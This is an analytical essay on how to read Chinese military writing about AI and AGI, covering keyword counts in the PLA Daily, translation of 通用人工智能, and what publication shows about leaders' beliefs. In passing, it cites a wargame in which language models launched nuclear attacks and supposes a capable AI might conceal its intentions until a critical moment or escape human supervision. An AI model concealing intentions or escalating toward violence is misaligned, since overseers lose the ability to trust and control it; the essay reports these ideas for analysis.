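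He searched the full text for Chinese keywords and identified themes from combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He did not sort the articles by hand or with an automated classifier. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it. Typical phrases were "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop".

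| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

The 3.4-fold rise that Lim emphasises comes mostly from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have published about 117 such articles in 2025. Growth in coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, and greater emphasis for about 36.

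Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. The statement is most likely to appear in these articles, but the share of them that included it rose by only about 13 percent. Since "roughly tripled" is an approximation, the true change in that share could be close to zero.

The raw count is still useful for judging what soldiers read. Someone who read the whole newspaper would have seen the statement about three times a week in 2025, compared with less than once a week in 2018. But the share is a better measure of whether contributors had become more insistent about human command, and it rose only modestly.

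Even that modest rise could be an artifact of the keyword search. A writer might use "human-in-the-loop" to describe an American rule, or a stage that the PLA should leave behind. For example, the clearest statement in Li and Ji's article, which is too recent for Lim's study, that a commander keeps the decision is about Ukrainians. If about 36 of the 153 matches in 2025 were of this kind, and hardly any in 2018, the share would not have risen. The search could also miss authors who defend human command in unusual words.

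Counting how often a theme appears can also hide disagreement. Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI, but some of the writers Takagi read expected AI to eventually dominate command decisions. An author can affirm the commander's authority and also propose automating most of his work, and a keyword search may record only the affirmation.

Lim's other counts suggest why the position appeals to officers. Articles defend human command in operational terms, such as commanders and battlefields, well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim cautions that operational language can still serve political purposes, including protecting the standing of professional officers. Even without AI, "the commander decides" is a simplification, because PLA commanders share leadership with political commissars under Party committees.

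Lim treats the repetition as evidence of institutional commitment, not sincerity. He contrasts it with the argument that Beijing is buying AI to make up for weak officers, and warns that purges could encourage officers to falsify the data that AI systems need.

He reports no separate count of articles about AGI, and his totals combine articles on narrow software with any about machines more capable than a general. In their 2025 essay, Rong and Hu discuss AI throughout and insist on human control, so a keyword search could count the essay as another affirmation of the commander's authority. But they also ask whether people could control a machine that capable at all, and the count would miss this doubt.

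## Whether the Chinese term means artificial general intelligence

A researcher who wants to count or quote PLA articles about AGI must first decide which Chinese terms to look for. The usual term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is ambiguous, so a translator's choice can turn a remark about a commercial chatbot into a forecast of a machine as capable as a senior military commander.

### The characters and the neighbouring terms

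The term has three pairs of characters. 通 (*tong*, "through" or "common") and 用 (*yong*, "use") form an everyday adjective for things that work in many settings, which appears in the Chinese name of General Motors. 人 (*ren*, "person") and 工 (*gong*, "work") make "artificial", and 智 (*zhi*, "wisdom") and 能 (*neng*, "ability") make "intelligence".

In English, "general" stands next to "intelligence", so an AGI sounds like an artificial copy of the general intelligence that people have. In Chinese, "general" comes first and describes "artificial intelligence" as a whole. In the CSET study *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) argued that this order removes the assumption that the machine must resemble a person. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the term refers to broadly capable AI, which might be less able than people, about as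 able, or more able in some or all areas. Chinese writers can also copy the English order, as 人工通用智能, but seldom do.

Word order is only a hint, since few people work out what a familiar term means from its grammar. The other terms an author could have chosen are often more helpful:

| Chinese | Usual English | Normal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 专用人工智能 | specialised AI | Software for a particular task |
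| 大模型 | large model | Existing software of the kind behind chatbots |
| 通用人工智能 | AGI or general-purpose AI | AI for many tasks, with its level of ability left open |
| 强人工智能 | strong AI | AI comparable to a person, sometimes with consciousness |
| 超级人工智能 | superintelligence | AI beyond human ability |

A search for 通用人工智能 alone would miss some of the clearest Chinese writing about AGI. The Chinese title of *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses 强人工智能 for AGI. The paper discusses machines whose "autonomous consciousness" people might fail to control, and how to give such machines human values. Gao Wen, who has briefed Xi on AI, is a co-author.

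Chinese authors also use the English abbreviation "AGI". Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, used it in 2025 for a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and placed superintelligence beyond it. Others use the term less carefully. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and treats the abbreviation there as a business buzzword. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, the scientist Song-Chun Zhu complains that entrepreneurs use the term to raise money. The same article notes that even within one Chinese company, people often don't share a definition of it.

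### How far Chinese usage matches English usage

Hannas and Chang later took the firmer position that the Chinese term means AGI. They told Kuo, in an interview for The Diplomat, that their team had by then studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that authors used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they said. They also said the computer scientist Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English. With a third author, they put "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" in the subtitle of *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), although they had rejected the English term as ambiguous three years earlier.

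The two positions are partly compatible. In 2022 they objected mainly to the English term, because people confused general problem-solving with emotion, consciousness and morality. Someone who sets those aside can call the same goal AGI. But the 2022 study allowed for a system less capable than people, while in the interview they described AGI as able to learn any intellectual task a human can. They did not report how many of the documents met that standard, so their finding is a good reason to take the AGI reading seriously, but it does not establish what the term means in any single passage.

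CSET's translators still follow the 2022 study. They used "general purpose AI" throughout their translation of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025) and explained in a note that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI. But Zhu, whom Yuan had interviewed, said that such a system must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on its own values. A chatbot that waits for a question fails the second requirement. The translators' default is sensible, but here it makes Zhu's ambitious goal sound like an ordinary product.

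### The 2017 plan and the dispute over Beijing's aims

The government's national AI plan of 2017 contains the term once, in a passage on research into "data-driven" mathematical models and theories. Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, treats this as the start of a long campaign and argues that AGI went from a distant research prospect in 2017 to an explicit policy goal by 2025. Johnson's evidence includes a state-backed institute for general AI that opened in Beijing in 2020, city and provincial programmes with the term in their titles, and the national "AI+" plan of August 2025. He also argues that Beijing pursues advanced research and wide adoption together, and he is right that a policy about factory software does not rule out an interest in AGI.

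Johnson's reading of the 2017 plan is less convincing. Theoretical research on general AI is a long way from a goal of building it, and in 2017 the term could easily have meant a program that handled several tasks instead of one. He also relies on a phrase about AI with "strong generalization capabilities", which he turns into "generalizable intelligence". In machine learning, generalisation means handling examples that were not in the training data. Even a program that only recognises ships needs this, because new images will show ships from different angles. Johnson quotes the plan's use of 通用人工智能, but then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

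Johnson's account of 2025 has a similar problem. He concluded that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy because the industry ministry discussed 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models. The ministry's phrase shares the word 通用 with the term for AGI but refers to an existing type of software.

Better evidence for his view comes from a meeting he does not mention, in April 2023, when the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* says this was the first such call in a published summary of a Politburo meeting. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the argument over this wording as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer argues that the leaders must have considered human-level AI, because almost everyone was talking about AGI after ChatGPT. The sceptic replies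 that the People's Daily soon explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. The sceptic adds that the industry ministry responded with modest projects, including data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips, and listed the subject alongside the metaverse.

Chan (2026) cites the same People's Daily article in *Does China care about AGI?* as evidence that the term means "general-purpose AI". But the passage he quotes also calls the technology "strong AI" and says it can reason from one case to another like a person and solve new problems creatively. These abilities suggest AI close to human level, although the contrast with specialised AI suggests only that the technology is broad. Heide quotes another official newspaper, the Economic Daily, which defined the term by "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" and did not use human ability as a standard. Chinese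 officials who read both newspapers could reasonably have disagreed about what the Politburo wanted.

Chan's broader case does not depend on the translation. He argues that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet, and do not expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything. He acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese AI companies openly pursue AGI. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke similarly find that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They use AGI to mean human-level AI, and report that most influential policy advisers see present methods as a promising step towards it but probably an inadequate one. If so, the advisers understand the strong concept of AGI but doubt that it is near.

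Neither study can settle what the PLA wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that he could not see into China's defence sector.

### The wording of the 2026 five-year plan

In March 2026, a month after Chan's article, the government published its five-year plan for 2026–2030. Its passage on AI models calls for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. National policy had already used the term in 2017, so that description is correct only if the term meant something other than AGI then.

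Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated the term as "artificial general intelligence". The state news agency's choice is some evidence of what the term means, but its translators may simply have used the standard equivalent. HKU's *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, an entry in a University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters, pairs the English term with a variant of the Chinese one that is common in Taiwan. A Chinese author who wants to say "AGI" has little choice but to use the ambiguous term.

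The surrounding text is more informative. The national plan's next sentence calls for developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models side by side. The plan therefore has a separate name for general-purpose systems that already existed, which suggests that 通用人工智能 meant something more advanced. The phrase also resembles the Beijing city government's 2023 call to explore "new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. The plan mentions embodied AI and swarm intelligence just before the phrase, so it probably covers several possible routes and not only larger chatbots.

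AGI is therefore the better translation here, though the drafters do not define it by comparison with human ability or set a date for reaching it. In the same passage, they call for faster breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies, but only for "exploration" of paths to AGI. Trivium China suggests that Beijing may doubt that making current models bigger is the only way to reach AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

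### What Rong and Hu mean by AGI

The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* thinks Rong and Hu chose their words to show that they meant AGI in the strong sense. The full Chinese term appears once, in the editor's note, followed by the letters "AGI". Rong and Hu then write only "AGI".

The letters "AGI" are weak evidence that a writer means artificial general intelligence, because Chinese companies use them loosely and a writer may choose them only for brevity. In his afterword, the editor, Ye Chaoyang, uses both the letters and the Chinese term, describing progress from specialised AI to 通用人工智能 and then asking where "AGI" is heading. The translator renders the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" to reflect its ambiguity, but an English reader could wrongly conclude that Ye had changed the subject.

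Rong and Hu's statements about AGI are harder to reconcile. The editor's note defines AGI as human-level intelligence. Early in the essay, they report the view that large models foreshadow a future AGI. Later they call large language models a representative form of AGI, which would mean that AGI already existed in January 2025. The idea was familiar in the Chinese technology press. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024) wrote that AI had entered a stage of 通用人工智能 represented by large models. Yet Rong and Hu end by advising readers how to prepare for AGI's arrival.

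The meaning that fits best changes from one claim to another:

| Claim in the essay | Meaning that fits best | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI can fake battlefield information and sway opinion before a war | Existing AI | More of something already visible in recent conflicts |
| AGI weapons will spread easily, and some will be immature | General-purpose AI | A danger that could arise within a few years |
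| AGI will greatly accelerate science and technology | Human-level AI, or close to it | A large change if such a machine appears |
| People may be unable to supervise AGI | AI beyond human ability | A possibility "one day" |

The essay therefore should not be read as a forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon. Rong and Hu give no date, and their most immediate-sounding claims require only software that existed when they wrote. It would also be wrong to dismiss the essay as being about chatbots, because their worry about supervision makes little sense unless they had a far more capable machine in mind.

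The ambiguity also affects their main conclusion, that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization did. This is a bold claim if they mean large language models, and events could soon prove it wrong. It is much less surprising if they mean a machine that equals people at most intellectual work, but nobody can test it until such a machine exists.

Chinese military publications sometimes support claims about AGI with evidence about existing language models. The wargame in which language models launched nuclear attacks is a good reason not to give those models control of weapons. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a more capable system might behave better, or might conceal its intentions until a critical moment.

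### Classifying a passage

An analyst can deal with this ambiguity by classifying each passage separately, and should work from the Chinese text where possible. Four checks cover most cases:

1. **Definition.** Look for a definition and note who wrote it. An editor's definition may not be the author's.
2. **Stated abilities.** Ask whether existing software can do what the author describes. Beating people at one task, such as tracking missiles, does not make a system an AGI. Doing most of a headquarters staff's intellectual work would.
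3. **Time horizon.** See whether the author treats the technology as present or future. Chinese verbs have no tense, so "AGI makes fewer mistakes" in English may have been a prediction in Chinese. A future date is only weak evidence of AGI, because narrow weapons also take years to develop.
4. **Contrast terms.** A contrast with specialised AI shows only that the system has many uses. A contrast with weak AI or human intelligence says more about its level.

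A passage is about AGI if it defines the term as human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, or describes such ability, and nothing else in it suggests existing software. It is about general-purpose AI if software already in use could do what the author describes. Otherwise the analyst should mark it "unclear", because the time horizon and contrast terms are not enough by themselves to show which one the author means.

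The first example is the abstract of *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (2024), by Gao, Shen and colleagues at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The second is Ye's remark about how far AI still has to go from weak to strong, and from specialised AI to 通用人工智能.

| Check | Gao and colleagues | Ye |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None, but the subject is large models (大模型) | None of his own; the editor's note on the same page specifies human level |
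| Stated abilities | Understanding language, logical reasoning, producing content | None |
| Time horizon | Present, with a look at future development | Distant |
| Contrast terms | None | Weak AI and specialised AI |

Gao and colleagues are writing about general-purpose AI rather than AGI. They expect large models to bring "unprecedented" opportunities and challenges for the military, but a technology can be unprecedented without being AGI, and everything they list was within reach of commercial models in 2024.

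Ye's remark is probably about AGI, because he described the technology as still far off when general-purpose chatbots had already been on sale for two years. But the human-level standard comes from the editor's note, so an analyst who found his sentence in a database without the rest of the newspaper page should mark it "unclear".

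## What a published article, or a missing subject, shows about belief

Even when a PLA article is clearly about AGI, its appearance in print could support four different claims:

- The author believes what he wrote.
- An editor was willing to print it.
- The institution endorses it.
- Leaders act on it.

Publication proves only that an editor was willing to print the article. It is easier to accept that an author believes a view if he has expressed it for years, or when it could harm his career. If the institution endorsed the view, it would probably appear in editorials, textbooks or training orders. Leaders can use budgets, orders and new units to act on a belief that no newspaper has printed.

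An institution can also endorse a view that some of its leaders reject. In February 1977 the People's Daily pledged to uphold whatever decisions Mao Zedong had made. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong 2018) recounts that Deng Xiaoping and other reformers fought the pledge inside the Central Committee, and that in May 1978 the newspaper printed an article that almost contradicted it. A foreigner who read the pledge in 1977 would have learned the official line but not that several powerful leaders disagreed with it.

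### Commitment without sincerity

Lim makes a similar distinction when he interprets the PLA Daily's repeated statements that a human commander has the final say over AI. He argues that because nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation, the repetition shows that the institution has endorsed this position and declined to revise it, even as its enthusiasm for AI grew. He calls this commitment. Sincerity would depend on what officers privately think, which readers cannot learn from the newspaper.

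A published commitment matters even when it is insincere. The PLA has told its soldiers for more than eight years that commanders bear responsibility for war, so if it gave that authority to a machine, officers could quote its own newspaper against the change. But the PLA could avoid this embarrassment quite easily by letting "final authority" come to mean approving a campaign plan, without announcing the change.

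Lim also argues that if Xi is using AI to make up for weakened commanders, he is imposing it on the military against its stated position. This is less convincing, because the newspaper belongs to the CMC, which Xi chairs. If he objected to what it printed about commanders, the editors would presumably have stopped printing it. A count of articles cannot show whether he agrees with the position or thinks it does not limit what he can do.

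The argument from repetition gives even less support to claims about AGI. The PLA Daily has printed the principle of human command hundreds of times, but Rong and Hu's essay on AGI was a single article. The essay may express their sincere belief without showing that the PLA is committed to their view.

### From two professors to the top leadership

The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* concludes that it seems wrong to assume that strategic thinking on AGI is absent from China's "uppermost echelons". The reasoning is roughly as follows:

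1. Hu is a prominent scholar at the academy that trains the PLA's most senior commanders.
2. The CMC's newspaper gave him and Rong a full page to write about AGI.
3. Some people in the PLA were therefore thinking seriously about AGI by January 2025.
4. It would be a mistake to assume that the country's top leaders were not.

The evidence is good except where the argument concerns what China's leaders believe. A professor might write about AGI because a leader asked him to, because he wants leaders to take an interest, or because everyone in his field is discussing it. The last explanation is plausible. In November 2024, two months before the essay appeared, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That recommendation would have given Chinese military scholars reason to write about AGI even if no Chinese leader had ever mentioned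 it.

Rong and Hu quote no Chinese leader, though they would have had every reason to do so if they were explaining a leader's instruction. The translator also notes Kyle Chan's observation that the term AGI did not come up when Xi led a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after the essay. This is weak evidence, since the Party publishes only a summary of such sessions, but it does not support the idea that the essay reflected a discussion among top leaders.

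The translator warns against assuming that Chinese leaders are not thinking about AGI, but does not claim that they are. Outsiders know so little about what these leaders discuss that the warning would be sensible even without Rong and Hu's essay, so the essay adds little support for it.

The translator is less careful in claiming that when Hu writes about AGI in the PLA Daily, "it is not futurism". Hu's rank and career are good reasons to read him closely, but much of his essay speculates about a technology that does not exist, and the editor's afterword begins by quoting a futurist.

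### What else could put an idea into print

Censorship keeps some of what authors believe out of print. Chan and Zhong describe the controls on the People's Daily, drawing on the account of a former commentary editor, Guoguang Wu. Party leaders chose subjects, set limits and revised drafts, and the most important editorials needed the general secretary's approval. In 1957, Deng Tuo, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, chose not to promote some of Mao's speeches. Mao called him "a dead man running the paper" and removed him. Editors who know such stories will cut a risky sentence before anyone asks them to.

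**Career incentives** can have the opposite effect and lead authors to add things they do not believe. An officer gains by repeating approved phrases and risks nothing. Lingua Sinica describes a military commentary that urged the PLA to cut its bureaucratic jargon because wordy orders could do harm on the battlefield. If the PLA thinks its officers write by formula, a stock sentence about keeping AI under human control is poor evidence of what its author thinks.

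Sentences that an author could safely have left out are more informative about the author's beliefs. Rong and Hu could have written only that AI must remain under human control, but they also asked whether people would be able to control an AGI at all. Raising that doubt brought them no obvious benefit, which is one of the better reasons to think they meant it.

Domestic propaganda encourages authors to find dangers in other countries' AI. Wang and colleagues cite a February 2025 post by the military commentary account Junzhengping, which warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box" after Google loosened its rules on military AI. They also quote Shi Haiming and colleagues at NUDT, who warned in the PLA Daily that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Shi and colleagues may well believe this, but their warning is about American weapons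 and does not show whether they would worry as much about Chinese ones.

Chinese publications for foreigners tend to leave out the PLA's weaknesses. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected the slogans the PLA uses to criticise itself. He writes in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) that none of them has appeared in the defence white papers China publishes for readers abroad. In testimony the same month, he said that English-language publications from China rarely carry bad news. When a Chinese officer warns about uncontrollable AI at an international conference, it is therefore hard to tell whether the officer is expressing real concern or being diplomatic. Rong and Hu's doubts are more credible because they wrote in Chinese, for soldiers.

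### Borrowed ideas

An idea can also appear in a Chinese military newspaper because it was already popular abroad. Everyone Rong and Hu cite by name is foreign, including Blainey, Hinton and Harari. If they cite Chinese scholars at all, they call them only "some scholars" or "some research teams".

Rong and Hu also credit the wargame in which language models launched nuclear attacks to Cornell University. The researchers worked at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. They had posted their paper on arXiv, an online archive that Cornell hosted, and journalists often credited arXiv papers to "Cornell University". Rong and Hu probably took the study from a news report and never checked the paper. Their account of the result is correct, as all five models that the researchers tested tended to escalate.

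The mistake is small, but it suggests that this part of the essay did not come from a PLA research programme on AGI. If Hu had tested language models in his own wargames, the results would have been much better evidence than a foreign study. He may have had such results and been unable to publish them, but nothing in the essay indicates whether he did.

People can sincerely hold an idea they borrowed. Most people who worry about AGI first read about it in someone else's work. Rong and Hu could have quoted foreign scientists who think people will control AI easily. Their choice of Hinton suggests that they found his warning important, or at least expected their readers to.

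Foreign analysts should not count a borrowed idea as independent confirmation. Suppose an American official already fears losing control of AGI because of Hinton's warnings, and then reads that PLA scholars, who also drew on Hinton, share the fear. He would be wrong to conclude that two rival militaries had reached the same judgement separately.

### Why armies must mean some of what they print

Blasko argues that the PLA's published criticism of itself is credible because an army that filled its newspaper with falsehoods would mislead its own officers. In compulsory political training, units study leaders' speeches and articles about shortcomings. He concludes that the PLA uses such criticism to "know itself" and that the criticism is "not a deception operation".

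His main evidence is a set of slogans, including the "five incapables" about weak officers. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston counted how often five of these slogans appeared in the PLA Daily up to 2018. The counts total 557, although an article with two slogans may be counted twice. The "five incapables" appeared in 163 articles.

Blasko then connects the slogans to actions. The PLA designed 17 large exercises in 2016 specifically to address the "five incapables". All four services trained senior leaders on the same problems in the summer of 2018, and the PLA cited another of the slogans when it issued a new training outline that year. An army that spends time and money correcting a weakness very probably believes it has that weakness.

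The case is much weaker for AGI. The slogans came from the CMC's chairmen, so we know the leadership endorsed them. They also describe problems that commanders can see in exercises. Exercises cannot show whether people would control a machine that does not yet exist, and no chairman has given the PLA a slogan about it. Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA’s Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC’s Goals*, recommend comparing what the PLA writes about itself with what it does and with what it could do but chooses not to.

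Official newspapers have also helped to predict policy. Chan and Zhong built an index from nearly two million articles in the People's Daily, starting with its first issue in 1946. They trained a program on five years of articles to predict whether an article had appeared on the front page, using its text and a few details such as its length, then tested it on the next three months of articles. If the program suddenly did much worse, or much better, the editors had probably changed their priorities.

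The researchers measured the program's success with a score called F1. Precision (*P*) is the share of the program's front-page guesses that were right, and recall (*R*) is the share of real front-page articles that it found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The index is the program's score for the earlier five years minus its score for the new quarter. If the program scored 0.70 on the earlier articles and 0.45 on the new ones, for example, the index would be 0.25. An index near zero means that the editors are choosing their front page much as before.

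The index rose months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978 and the faster reforms of 1993, but the researchers already knew the outcome of these events when they tested it. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (Zhong, 2024) reports that the index later suggested China would make no large concessions in trade talks with the United States, two weeks before the talks failed.

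The index also missed some major changes. It did not predict the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began as a covert operation against his opponents, or the government's 2008 stimulus, a response to a sudden crisis. It did not detect the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989 or the pause in reform that followed. On 4 June the newspaper printed only one short article about the suppression.

The People's Daily helps to predict policies that need many people's cooperation, because leaders have to explain those policies first. If the PLA wanted every brigade to collect better data for AI, its newspaper, the PLA Daily, would probably prepare officers for the change. A secret project to build AGI would need only a few laboratories and a large supply of chips, and publicity would alert the United States. The PLA Daily could therefore be a good guide to how ordinary units will use AI but a poor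 guide to whether China has such a project.

The index's success also can't make a single essay more predictive, because Chan and Zhong searched thousands of articles for changes in what the editors put on the front page. Rong and Hu's essay is one article on page 7 of a different newspaper.

### Cases that researchers could check later

Analysts have sometimes compared their reading of a closed government with its secret records. During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission studied German radio and newspapers. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) explains that the unit's analysts tried to work out the aims of Nazi propaganda and the policy calculations behind them. Alexander George later checked their conclusions against captured German documents in a book, which the CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*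 reviews.

British analysts were especially good at interpreting German promises of retaliation by a new weapon. They assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead Germans about their country's growing power, because disappointment would damage his credibility. They inferred that the weapon was real and reasoned that he would not promise it too long before it was ready, which helped them estimate the date. Blasko similarly argues that a government has good reason not to deceive its own people about some things.

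In one notable failure, the American unit missed signs of German concern about North Africa because nobody had told its analysts to look for them. The analysts kept searching for German fears of an invasion across the English Channel. A researcher who searches the PLA Daily only for articles on targeting could similarly miss concerns about AGI elsewhere in the newspaper.

In one case, scholars could compare China's public statements with a secret record. In 1961, after the disaster of the Great Leap Forward, the leadership publicly reaffirmed its faith in the "mass line", its doctrine of relying on the people. That year the PLA was also printing a secret *Bulletin of Activities* for regimental commanders and their superiors. Foreigners obtained 29 issues, and the Hoover Institution later published a collection of them in English. *China's Secret Military Papers* compares the bulletin with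 the public line.

Time's *The Nude on the Basketball Court, and Other Chinese Stories* reported that the papers reflected persistent discontent in the army. Taiwan Today, a Taiwanese government magazine that had every reason to publicise bad news from the mainland, said one issue described serious disturbances in six of the seven districts of Hunan province. Foreigners who already read Chinese military literature closely seem to have found fewer surprises in the papers about military doctrine. So in 1961 the PLA's open publications were a better guide to how it planned to fight than to its political troubles.

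Western analysts made a different mistake about the Soviet Union. Soviet military manuals described how to fight and win a nuclear war, while civilian leaders said that such a war would be suicide for both sides. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* describes a common Cold War interpretation that the manuals revealed Soviet intentions and the civilians' statements were camouflage.

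Interviews with former Soviet defence officials later suggested otherwise. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet leaders understood that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, even while they supported preparations to fight one. Hines (1995) used such testimony in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* to re-examine American interpretations in more detail. Former officials may have wanted to look wiser than they had been, but their testimony is a reason not to assume that the most aggressive text best reflects what leaders believe.

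The same could be true of Chinese leaders and AI. Xi could sincerely want AI to remain under human control and still approve weapons that make this difficult, because he fears the United States will build them first. Neither his statement to Trump nor a PLA article about autonomous weapons would then be a lie.

### How far one article should change an estimate

A striking article can be weak evidence of what leaders believe, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Chinese leaders take AGI seriously as a military matter. If they do, an essay like Rong and Hu's is 90 percent likely to appear. If they do not, it is still 60 percent likely, because scholars follow foreign debates and editors have a regular column to fill. When such an essay appears, the analyst should therefore raise the 30 percent estimate only to about 39 percent.

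After reading the essay, the analyst should estimate the chance that leaders take AGI seriously as:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39 percent

The essay fits the idea that leaders care about AGI very well, but it fits the alternative almost as well. Different assumptions give quite different results:

| What the analyst observes | Chance if leaders take AGI seriously | Chance if they do not | Estimate, starting from 30% |
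|---|---|---|---|
| A signed essay on AGI | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| No essay on AGI | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A signed essay, if serious leaders would restrict the subject | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| An editorial on AGI | 20% | 2% | 81% |

An editorial would be much stronger evidence because editors would hardly ever print one unless the leadership were interested. This holds even though an editorial would be unlikely either way.

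If China's leaders would stop officers from discussing AGI in public once they took it seriously, a published article on AGI is slight evidence that they did not yet take it seriously. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how Beijing treats sensitive technology before deciding whether the article raises or lowers the probability that leaders took AGI seriously.

Copies of the essay on other websites should not change the estimate further. A second essay by different authors would count for more, unless they were also repeating Hinton.

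The calculation concerns only the leaders. The essay comes close to proving that someone in the PLA has thought seriously about AGI.

### Risks that the RAND study seldom found

Missing subjects are harder to interpret, because an analyst has no text to examine. In the journals and news articles they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found little about several risks that Western specialists often discuss, including uncontrolled AI, escalation, political instability and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They call these omissions potential "blind spots", but they also admit that they cannot tell why PLA researchers wrote so little about them. They suggest three possible explanations:

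- PLA researchers are not interested in the risks or do not appreciate them.
- They discuss them only in classified or internal journals.
- The PLA leaves at least some of these problems to civilian researchers who specialise in safety.

The least likely explanation is that PLA writers generally failed to notice the risks. In the PLA Daily's theory articles from 2023, Takagi found warnings that weapons could escape control or start a war that nobody intended. Other authors feared that a crisis could escalate beyond control because fighting moved faster than political leaders could decide. He thought these points resembled those in American articles. PLA writers might have lost interest in the risks by 2024, but they could hardly have been unaware of them.

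Rong and Hu raised both dangers in January 2025, in the middle of the period that Wang and colleagues studied. The RAND study's reference list does not include their essay. The team evidently knew the PLA Daily column in which it appeared, because the list includes four other articles from that column, printed on 31 December 2024 and on 23 January, 18 February and 20 May 2025. The team's keywords may have missed the essay, or someone may have read it and left it out because it was not about kill chains or logistics. The omission therefore does not show that the team overlooked the essay. Similarly, a subject's absence from a Chinese journal does not show that PLA researchers have never thought about it.

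Including the essay would have made it harder to suggest that the PLA might not appreciate the risk of losing control. The finding would have stood, because one essay among more than 100 texts is still "little".

Secrecy plausibly explains some of the gaps. The PLA would have good reason to restrict a study of how AI might affect its own nuclear forces in a crisis, and the *Bulletin of Activities* shows that the PLA has reserved frank discussion for senior officers before. Secrecy is less able to explain gaps in writing about the general danger of losing control, because PLA Daily authors discussed that danger openly in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

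Some evidence also suggests that civilians have taken on part of the work. Wang and colleagues cite the AI safety framework that China's internet regulator published in September 2025 as an example of discussion outside the military. An engineer at a missile institute might reasonably think that other people were responsible for dealing with uncontrolled AI.

The RAND study suggests another explanation in its discussion of a different gap. The team found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although civilian authorities had issued several rules on what AI may produce. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted. Authors who write about faster targeting may similarly assume that a commander will remain in control and see no need to discuss what happens if he loses it. That would be more worrying than secrecy, because nobody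 would be working on the problem.

The gaps could also exist partly because the researchers sometimes had only an abstract or summary to read. An engineer who mentions that his drones might behave unpredictably will probably do so near the end of the full paper.

The reason PLA publications neglect some risks matters for diplomacy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could discuss these risks through official or unofficial channels. If PLA researchers do not appreciate a risk, American experts could usefully explain it. If the PLA studies it in secret, its officers may be unable to say much. If the PLA has left the subject to civilians, a meeting between military engineers would bring together the wrong people.

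### The purges and falsified data

Lim found a more specific gap. Military AI often depends on reports people write, such as records of training, supplies and readiness. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear in a purge may report that his unit is ready when it is not. Software trained on such reports could pass false information on to commanders as an objective assessment.

The PLA Daily increasingly discusses both parts of this problem. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with training data or its quality. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were 71 in the first half of 2026. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared 6 times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year.

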